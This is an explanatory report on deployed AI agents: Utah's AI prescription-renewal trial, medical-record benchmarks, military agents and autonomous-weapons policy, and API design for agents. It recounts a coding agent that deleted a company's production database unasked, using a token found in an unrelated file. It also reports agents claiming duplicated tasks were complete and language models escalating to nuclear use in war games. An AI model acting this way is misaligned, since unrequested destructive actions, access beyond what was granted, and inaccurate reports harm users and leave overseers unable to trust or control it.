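Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that welcomes the trial, calls the results "very reasonable" and highlights the 97%. That figure comes from a review process that favoured the system. The second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could remove disagreements but not add any. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, who saw the AI's recommendation and may have deferred to it (automation bias). They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a stomach ulcer, they would not learn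 of one from the file.

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave AP a similar example. Blood thinners can become dangerous when a patient develops an ulcer, and Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Access to the patient's full medical record could help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should make such access a condition of the trial.

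About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious incident, and that disagreements between the system and the doctors carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

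The number of patients limits what the absence of incidents can prove. Phase one covers 250 patients, and the trial was still in that phase when the state published its results, so the results probably cover no more than 250 patients. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 250 renewals would pass without a case of it about 78% of the time (0.999^250). Finding no serious harm in 250 renewals is even statistically compatible with a true rate of about 12 in 1,000.

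Medical organisations object mainly to the later phases. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The signatories wrote that each renewal needs a new clinical assessment and that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

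The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and that the system would have to prove safe before it moved to the next phase. This answers the objection to phase one, but the trial has not yet produced the evidence needed to justify phase three.

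Supporters have a good point about the care patients would otherwise get. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of their area. Some patients who can't get an appointment will stop taking their medicine. Comparing the system with a careful consultation may therefore be too strict. It would be more informative to have independent reviewers judge a mix of renewals by the system and by ordinary doctors, without knowing which were which.

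Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports the legal scholar Michelle Mello's concern that the trial had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Mello also notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. But the company has malpractice insurance, and its agreement with Utah preserves patients' right to sue.

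Utah announced three more clinical trials on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one, August AI will also renew prescriptions. In another, Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the system may choose from eight creams and gels, and that a doctor will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. This time the company met the licensing board beforehand, and the board chose the physician who will oversee the reviews.

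The new Nolla trial starts with safer drugs than Doctronic's, but HealthDay reports that each Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Doctronic, by contrast, must tell pharmacists when a renewal came from an AI system. Pharmacists who see only a clinician's name have less reason to double-check the prescription.

### What an average success rate leaves out

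Researchers can test agents on copies of medical records without risk to patients. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives each task its own FHIR server, loaded with one patient's record. The agent can read laboratory results, medication lists and clinical notes, and it can order medication, make referrals, book appointments and message patients. This resembles hospital work more closely than an exam question does, because the agent has to find the facts itself.

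Agents make many mistakes even on simpler tests, where they only have to answer questions about a patient's record. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), the best system answered 77% of questions correctly. The paper calls this "well below the bar for autonomous clinical use" and says a person should verify the answers.

*FHIRPath-QA* (2026) tested small OpenAI models, which are old by current standards, and none exceeded 42% accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini reached that figure when it read the records directly to answer clinicians' questions. Another 17% of its attempts failed outright, and 41% gave a wrong answer. A nurse can see when an attempt has failed outright and loses a few minutes looking for the answer herself, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

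Better searching can expose errors in how agents interpret records. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) gave agents extra guidance on using FHIR records, and they completed more tasks under strict scoring but became worse at recognising when a record held too little evidence for an answer. An agent that finds nothing will report "insufficient evidence", which is sometimes correct by accident. Once it finds the records, it has to interpret them, and mistakes that the failed search had hidden appear.

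For a hospital choosing between agents, the overall score could point to the wrong one. Suppose it asks two agents the same 1,000 questions:

| Invented test results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 770 | 820 |
| "Not found", although the record exists | 215 | 120 |
| Wrong date for a routine visit | 14 | 40 |
| "No allergy", although the record lists one | 1 | 20 |

Agent B has the better average but is far more dangerous. Agent A wastes more of the staff's time, but when it fails, someone usually just has to go back to the record. Agent B might still be acceptable for drafts if a doctor checks the allergy list before every prescription. It would be a poor choice for any task where its answer goes straight to a pharmacy.

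Before testing an agent, the hospital should decide which errors could seriously harm a patient and set a separate limit on how often each may occur. Lower limits require more test cases. For example, to be 95% confident that an agent misses an allergy less than once in 1,000 relevant cases, the hospital would need to test it on about 3,000 such cases without a miss.

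## Agents in defence

Armed forces use agents for work ranging from paperwork to weapons, and some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. A strike on the wrong building is irreversible, whereas an officer can find errors in a summary of a supply rule by checking it against the rule itself.

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

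| Use | Documented in use | On trial, planned or only announced | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and supply | Assistants that staff build for themselves | AI that helps manage classified documents (trial); a purchasing agent (an idea) | What to do with the draft or summary |
| Planning and intelligence | Little that outsiders can check | A planning prototype; a network of agents for commanders | Which plan or target to approve, according to officials |
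| Cyber defence | Almost nothing public | Almost nothing public | Not public |
| Choosing targets and steering weapons | AI-assisted drones and other weapons under remote human control | A US command for autonomous weapons, planned for October 2027 | Whether to strike, according to officials |

### Office work and supply

The Department of War opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer. Kelly (2026) writes in *Gemini for Government* that staff can use it to build agents for unclassified work without programming skills. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using these agents to write after-action reports, turn images of documents into memos and analyse financial data.

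The department's AI office, CDAO (2026), reports that 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The number deployed doesn't show how many are still in use. Many may also be closer to workflows than to agents, since the department's standards office describes them as assistants for "specific, repeatable workflows".

These agents can do more once they connect to live records. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) says staff can link them to the department's data platform through its APIs. The same slides include a "Smart Procurement" agent but label it "visionary". If such an agent could place orders, it could repeat the saline mistake with spare parts.

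A trial announced in October 2026 involves more sensitive work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department will use AI to help manage how it classifies and declassifies information. If the AI marks a document too secret, colleagues may struggle to get it, but marking it too low is worse because nobody can make the document secret again once someone releases it. Human reviewers would therefore do best to concentrate on documents that the AI proposes to downgrade.

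### Planning and intelligence

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, chose Scale AI to lead work on Thunderforge, a prototype that uses agents to help military staff draft plans and test them in simulations. Because the contract is for a prototype, it is not evidence that commanders rely on the system.

The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced on 25 June 2026 that it was building a broader "network of AI agents" to give commanders better information faster, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. He said human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision.

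Even so, an agent can shape a person's decision. Suppose an agent examines 200 sites and proposes 40 as targets, and an officer decides whether to approve each one. No person has looked at the other 160, so if one of them is a missile launcher, the officer's review will miss it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has provided one of the few outside views of such projects. It surveyed officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects in the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

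- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six who found risks may have done so because they tested their systems well. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because a system that passed its tests can still fail when an enemy changes tactics. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and some involved AI systems that are not agents.

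### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

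The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the directive.

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes and attack any radar truck of a certain type. Nobody looks at each truck before the drone attacks it. The directive does not prohibit this. The commander exercises her judgment before the launch, when she chooses the area, time limit and type of target. Whether that judgment is "appropriate" would depend on circumstances such as how many civilian vehicles are likely to be in the area.

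The directive does impose several specific requirements:

- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.
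- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

Weapons exempt from the senior approvals include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the approval process to other weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through it.

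The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so an agent that just proposes targets may fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that takes a target from detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

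On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a yearly review. The department does not appear to have published the update by early December.

The memorandum also says no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This followed a dispute over suppliers' limits on how their models could be used. As part of its January 2026 push to become an "AI-first" force, the department decided suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance,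 and that the department then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The department's own rules matter more if suppliers can't impose such limits.

### From approving a strike to watching one

The US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains the usual terms for this difference. A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs a person's decision to attack, while one with a human "on the loop" can attack by itself under a person's supervision.

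The department told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about the present does not contradict the doctrine, because the passage is about the future. The public cannot check the passage's wording, since the latest edition of the doctrine available online dates from 2018.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach initial operation by 1 October 2027 and that Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

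Advocates of such systems usually cite the war in Ukraine. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. This is strong evidence that drones are effective, but not that autonomy is. People still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, according to NPR findings cited in the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. However, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate drones in small groups, usually of three.

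Banner and Backbone reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" international rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making them binding. Meanwhile, allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Australia's coalition partners use three official wordings. A commander in a joint operation may therefore receive targets from an ally's agent without knowing what human review that ally requires.

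### Could two states' cyber agents escalate by themselves?

Less is publicly known about cyber defence than about other uses of agents in defence. A military has good reason to hide what its agents look for and how they respond, because an attacker could use that information. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, so it does not indicate which of these agents' actions people must approve.

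SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has published an essay on how such agents might escalate a conflict without either government deciding to do so. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two states deploy agents to attack and defend computer networks.
2. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive and complex attacks get through more defences.
3. The defending agent learns that active defence, such as disrupting the attacker's computers, works better than passive defence.
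4. Each side's behaviour provokes the other, until the attacks have real-world consequences. SIPRI adds that proper human oversight and procedures for managing escalation could prevent this.

The first step is plausible, since attackers already appear to use agents, as in the suspected hacking of South Korean banks. There is much less evidence for the next two, because a language-model agent learns from experience only if its owner retrains it or lets it keep notes. The trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied did learn from experience, but they learned to trade with restraint. Cyber agents could learn either restraint or aggression, depending on what their owners reward. A defensive agent rewarded only for stopping intrusions might learn to attack foreign computers. A large penalty for accessing those computers would discourage this.

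The last step rests mostly on analogy, such as SIPRI's comparison with the 2010 Flash Crash. The exchange could pause trading that day, but two hostile states have no shared operator to pause their agents, so a cyber conflict could be harder to stop. It could also develop more slowly, because a defender may need days to work out who attacked it, whereas trading programs could react to new prices at once.

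The spiral grows only if each intrusion draws, on average, more than one in reply. Suppose, for illustration, that one side makes 10 intrusions and each side answers every intrusion with an average of 1.5 of its own. The sixth reply then contains about 114 intrusions. If the average is 0.8 instead, the sixth reply contains fewer than three. A limit on how many actions an agent may take outside its own network could therefore determine whether a conflict grows or fades.

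This also qualifies the claim that neither state decides to escalate, because somebody has to give a defensive agent permission to act on foreign computers. A government that confines its agent to its own network can still be attacked, but its agent cannot retaliate.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyber weapons could plausibly lead to catastrophe, a stronger claim than SIPRI makes. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. Rival militaries are unlikely to test their cyber agents together, but AI companies could test the commercial models that some of those agents may use.

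### War games with language models

Researchers have had language models play governments to test how likely they are to escalate conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight countries over 14 days, with one model controlling all eight in each game. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each day, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

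All five models showed some hard-to-predict escalation, even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases, a country in the game used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would behave.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines newer frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. This is not necessarily reassuring, because careful reasoning can still lead a model to strike first. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation. This wider range is useful because tests also need to show whether a model will choose a peaceful option when it has one.

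Human players escalate too, so a fair test of language models needs to compare them with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of language models and 214 national security experts to an invented crisis between the United States and China. The responses were broadly similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions.

A military planner could fairly object that these games do not resemble advisory use. The models play national leaders, with no lawyers or allies to consult and no responsibility for real deaths. In a headquarters, a model would draft options and an officer would choose among them. The games therefore cannot show how often an armed force with an AI adviser would go to war.

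But advice can affect the choice even when the officer remains in command. In its work on nuclear risk, SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support systems could push leaders to react faster and so increase the risk of miscalculation. Speed is an explicit aim of the revised US targeting doctrine, under which AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". If a model drafts four options and three are strikes, an officer with two minutes to decide may not think of a fifth. A model's general tendency to escalate could influence real decisions in this way, although the war games do not measure how strongly.

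Researchers could measure it directly by giving groups of officers the same invented crisis and time limit. Some groups would have a model's advice and the others only advice from human staff, and the researchers would compare the officers' orders. A military could publish the results without revealing real plans.

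## Connecting an agent to an interface designed for people

Interfaces designed for people leave out many checks that a careful buyer or programmer would make anyway. The table lists six habits these interfaces depend on, with invented examples from the hospital and its saline supplier.

| What the interface expects of the user | With a human buyer | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads labels in context | A button says "Confirm" under the heading "Standing orders". The buyer sees that it starts a weekly delivery. | The agent presses "Confirm" to place a single order, and saline arrives every week. |
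| Acts at human speed | The site reserves stock for 30 minutes while the buyer fills in a form. | The agent opens 200 forms in a minute to compare options and reserves the whole warehouse. |
| Notices an absurd result | The total includes $9,000 for delivery. The buyer looks again and finds a mistyped address. | The agent records the total and reports a successful order. |
| Asks when unsure | The ward's note says "the usual". The buyer rings the ward. | The agent repeats the ward's last order, which was a one-off. |
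| Uses a login for one purpose | The buyer logs in to track a delivery and does only that. | The agent logs in to track a delivery, finds it late and cancels it, because the login allows that too. |
| Reads a warning before a destructive step | The site warns that closing a delivery address will cancel 12 open orders. The buyer stops. | The agent closes the address through the API, which gives no warning. |

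People fail at all of this too. Tired buyers click through warnings, and many offices share one login. But a site with human users can manage with weak checks, because people are slow and will usually phone about a $9,000 delivery charge. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab says that agents move faster than people and that their actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for. An agent that has made a mistake also tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help, as Railway had just seen.

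### A warning on the screen and none in the API

Developers usually put a warning in the page because that is where a person will read it. When the person agrees, the page sends a request to the API, which carries it out. A program that calls the API directly skips the page and its warning. Skipping the warning worked well enough when a programmer had decided in advance exactly what the program would delete.

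PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records, and it kept its database with Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry dates the deletion of that database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

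1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
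4. It sent a single request, "volumeDelete", with the volume's identifier. Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the live data of PocketOS's customers. The deletion took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared as well, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

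Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had also told the agent to avoid them in its own project rules, but these rules were only text for the model to read. Railway's API required no confirmation, and its token allowed far more access than PocketOS needed.

Abdelwahab concedes much of this. Until that week, a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while the same deletion on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, so the interface for people was safer. But Crane says that every token had full power, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Abdelwahab's narrower tokens are limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation, so a token for managing the live site's domains could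 still have deleted the live database.

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, for the French outlet Numerama, that many people online blamed Crane himself. The criticism is that PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane replies that he did not know what the token could do. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

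When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain a failure will write a plausible explanation from the text in its context, whether or not it is correct. The record of what the agent searched for and sent is more reliable.

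Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. It later recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that no agent can complete by itself. His first suggestion was to make the user type the volume's name, but an agent can easily do that. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message, would work better as long as the agent cannot read the messages. An API has no screen to show a confirmation prompt, but it can hold the request until the user answers by another route.

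A delay is simpler and does not interrupt the many scripts that delete things legitimately. It only helps if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. PocketOS noticed at once because its service stopped working, but a company might not miss a deleted archive for months.

### When an order times out

An agent can do damage by sending a request that nobody wanted, as the PocketOS agent did, or by sending a valid request twice. Suppose that 2% of the 1,000 orders the invented hospital's agent places each month, or 20, time out, meaning that the agent's software stops waiting before a reply arrives. Ten of these orders never reached the supplier. The other ten went through, but the replies were lost. The agent receives the same error in both cases. If it retries all 20, it duplicates ten orders of $5,000 each, and the hospital buys $50,000 of saline that it did not need. If it retries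 none of them, the hospital doesn't receive ten of the deliveries it ordered.

An idempotency key solves most of this. It is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and not carry it out twice:

```
POST /orders
Idempotency-Key: ward7-request-3316
{
  "item": "saline-0.9-1L",
  "unit": "case",
  "quantity": 100,
  "deliver_to": "Main stores",
  "deliver_by": "2026-10-14"
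}
```

The supplier stores the key with the order. On a later request it looks the key up first. The payment company Stripe also compares the contents, and if the invented supplier follows the same rule, the outcomes are these:

| What the agent sends after the timeout | If the first order went through | If it never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| The same order with the same key | The supplier returns the original order number. One delivery. | The supplier creates the order. One delivery. |
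| The same order with a new key | The supplier creates a second order. Two deliveries. | The supplier creates the order. One delivery. |
| A changed order with the same key | The supplier refuses it, because the contents differ. One delivery. | The supplier creates the changed order. One delivery. |

If the agent reuses each order's original key, it can retry all 20 orders without the hospital paying for duplicates. But a language model writes each request from scratch and may write a new key. The supplier then cannot tell the retry from a second order.

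Computing the key from the request does not fully prevent this. The scheme in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and a block of time. If the agent changes "Main stores" to "Main stores, dock 2", or retries just after the block of time ends, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate order. The scheme can also block a valid order. If two wards each need 100 cases on the same morning, the second order could have the same key as the first, and the supplier would ignore it. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each ward's request, store it, and attach it to every attempt, whatever the model writes.

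Retries can also happen without the model. Many software libraries resend a failed request automatically. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that such hidden retries cut the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and the like, and introduced faults on purpose. For the six strongest models, the results depended mainly on whether a check could show what had happened:

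| What happened to the first request | What the agent finds if it checks | Tasks with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply got lost | The finished action | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and went through later | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | No error, so no reason to check | 74% |

In the middle row, even a careful agent can place a duplicate order. The hospital's agent sends an order at 9:00, gets a timeout, checks the supplier's order list at 9:01 and doesn't find the order. It orders again. At 9:02 the first order goes through. Li proves that no policy of checking and then retrying can avoid this unless the agent knows the longest time a request might take. Until the first order appears, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the order had failed.

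Waiting longer helps only if the delay is short and known. When Li's delayed requests always took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait avoided duplicates in 99% of tasks. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of tasks. Under the same variable delays, agents with keys had duplicates in 8% of tasks and finished in about a minute. Overall, offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% of tasks to 4%. None of the 432 retries with an unchanged key produced a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

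These services were simulated, and such faults may be much rarer in real ones. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models referred the problem to a human operator in 87% of cases. When a service did provide a list of past actions, they usually trusted it, even if it was out of date, and they produced more duplicates. A supplier whose order list updates slowly should therefore state how long the delay is.

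The hospital also cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate. The agent reported the work as completed in 90% of the tasks that contained one, so someone has to compare the supplier's order list with the wards' requests.

Small differences in wording can affect which key an agent chooses. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and, in some versions of the test, a second key that would not work. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 cases, it retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes under either label, so the problem may not last, but a hospital cannot assume that its model is equally reliable.

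Keys also don't show whether an interrupted order went through. If the hospital's server crashes just after sending an order, its records will show the order as started but not finished when it restarts. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, simulated such crashes with software that would neither resend an unfinished action nor treat it as successful. There were no duplicates, but when Xu switched off the step that checks the outcome with the receiving system, all 100 crashes that followed a completed action remained unresolved. In the hospital's case, the ward would still not know whether its saline was coming. Xu's complete system also handled only about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest version. That hardly matters for 45 orders a day, though it could for a payment company.

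### Crowding

Many services stay usable because the effort of using them limits how often people do. A buyer who has to wait on the telephone will not call every half hour to ask about a delivery, but an agent can do so with almost no effort from its owner.

Suppose the saline supplier has five clerks who each work eight hours a day and spend six minutes on a call. Together they can take 400 calls a day. If one buyer at each of 100 hospitals calls three times a day, the clerks receive 300 calls. If each hospital's agent instead calls every half hour during the working day, they receive 1,600. No agent has acted unreasonably, and a hospital whose agent called less often would still wait in the same queue.

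Bookings that are free to cancel have the same weakness. A carrier with 60 delivery slots can serve 40 hospitals that need one slot each. But if each hospital's agent holds three slots until the supplier confirms a date, the agents try to hold 120. Some hospitals then find no free slot, and trucks later run half empty because the agents cancel their spare slots too late for anyone else to use them.

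Stein mentions government websites and emergency telephone lines as services that agents with general-purpose tools could flood, but describes this kind of risk as mostly theoretical so far. Spammers have already used language models on a large scale. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, cite a program called Akirabot that posted model-written messages on more than 80,000 websites and got past the tests meant to keep programs out. This shows that software can fill in thousands of forms, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary customers' agents would overload a service.

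Most APIs limit how many requests an account may send. Web pages have no standard way to specify which actions an agent may take or how often, and Marro and Torr expect some site owners to respond by banning agents. The internet company Cloudflare already sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless decoy pages. A supplier could take gentler measures, such as publishing delivery updates that agents can read without calling anyone, taking a small deposit for each reserved slot, or limiting each hospital's bookings if it can tell which hospital an agent works for. An emergency line has fewer options because it cannot charge callers or safely turn them away.

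### Screen, API or an interface for agents

An organisation that connects an agent to a supplier can let the agent operate the supplier's website, let it call the supplier's existing API, or ask the supplier for an interface designed for agents.

| | Operating the screen | Calling the existing API | Using an interface built for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speaks for it | It works with almost any supplier and needs no new software on the supplier's side | Exact fields, definite replies, and often limits on permissions and speed | The supplier can build in the questions that a clerk would have asked |
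| What speaks against it | It is slow, a new page layout can confuse the agent, and a login usually allows everything | The documentation takes a programmer's knowledge for granted, and warnings are rare | Somebody has to build and maintain it, and few suppliers have |
| What the agent meets before a serious step | The warnings written for people | Usually nothing | A trial result and a request for confirmation |

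Agents have become much better at using graphical interfaces. Marro and Torr report that the best score on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026. People score 78%. Marro and Torr still describe using a screen as less efficient than using an API. Retrying an order through a web form also risks duplicating it, because a form rarely lets the user attach an idempotency key.

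For routine orders, an existing API with keys is usually the better choice. Its main drawback is that an agent reading its description has to infer business rules that the supplier expects any developer to know, such as that a pallet can go only to an address with a forklift. Marro and Torr suggest adding a plain-text explanation to each function. They also suggest labelling the buttons on web pages with the matching API request, so that an agent that starts on the screen can switch to the API.

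An interface for agents can go further and offer a trial run. In this invented exchange, the agent has again confused bags with cases:

```
POST /orders/preview
{ "item": "saline-0.9-1L", "unit": "case", "quantity": 1200 }

200 OK
{
  "total_bags": 14400,
  "total_usd": 60000,
  "usual_quantity": 100,
  "confirmation": "email to the hospital's buyer",
  "preview_id": "p-5521"
}
```

Nothing ships yet. The reply gives the model a number of bags to compare with the 1,200 requested in the ward's note, and shows how much the hospital usually orders. If the model misses the mistake, the supplier still emails a human buyer before accepting the order.

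Li would give every such interface a standard field for the idempotency key, a way to look up the status of any action, and a stated limit on how long a request may remain in progress. MCP already lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint.

Railway offers an MCP server that lets the customer choose which projects an agent may reach and gives the agent access that expires after a short time. An agent can still misuse a tool on the server's fixed list, so Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. An agent that can also run commands on the customer's computer may find an old token in a file and use it to bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard. A customer who adopts the safer interface therefore also has to remove the credentials for the old one.

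Safety messages also need care, and should describe only checks that the software can make. One of Li's safeguards included a message saying that the software would check before any request was repeated. With that message, GPT-6 Sol referred delayed requests to a person in 3% of tasks, down from 12%. It produced duplicates in 71% of tasks, up from 50%, because the check could not detect a request still in progress.

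### Agents and closed platforms

An agent that operates the screen does not need the platform's cooperation, and some researchers see this as the technology's great benefit. Marro and Torr argue that many online services are closed to each other because connections are expensive to build and because a dominant company gains from keeping its customers' data and contacts where rivals cannot reach them. Agents weaken both barriers, since they can translate between data formats cheaply and, where a company refuses to offer an API, use its web pages as a customer would. People could then move to another service, or use several at once, without losing what they had stored. The hospital's agent, for example, might compare ten suppliers' prices even though none of them wants to make comparison easy.

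Marro and Torr's own list of caveats is long:

- Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection from malicious pages.
- An agent can match the wrong fields when it moves data, and nobody may notice that the copy is corrupt.
- Improvised connections accumulate, and an update to one service can break several others.
- Many platforms' terms forbid automated access, and the law is unclear.
- Heavy traffic from agents costs platforms money and may reduce their income from advertising.
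- Customers may escape one platform only to become dependent on the company that provides their agent.

They think engineers and regulators can solve these problems. They propose signed documents that state what each agent may do and how often, and software that checks every action against those documents.

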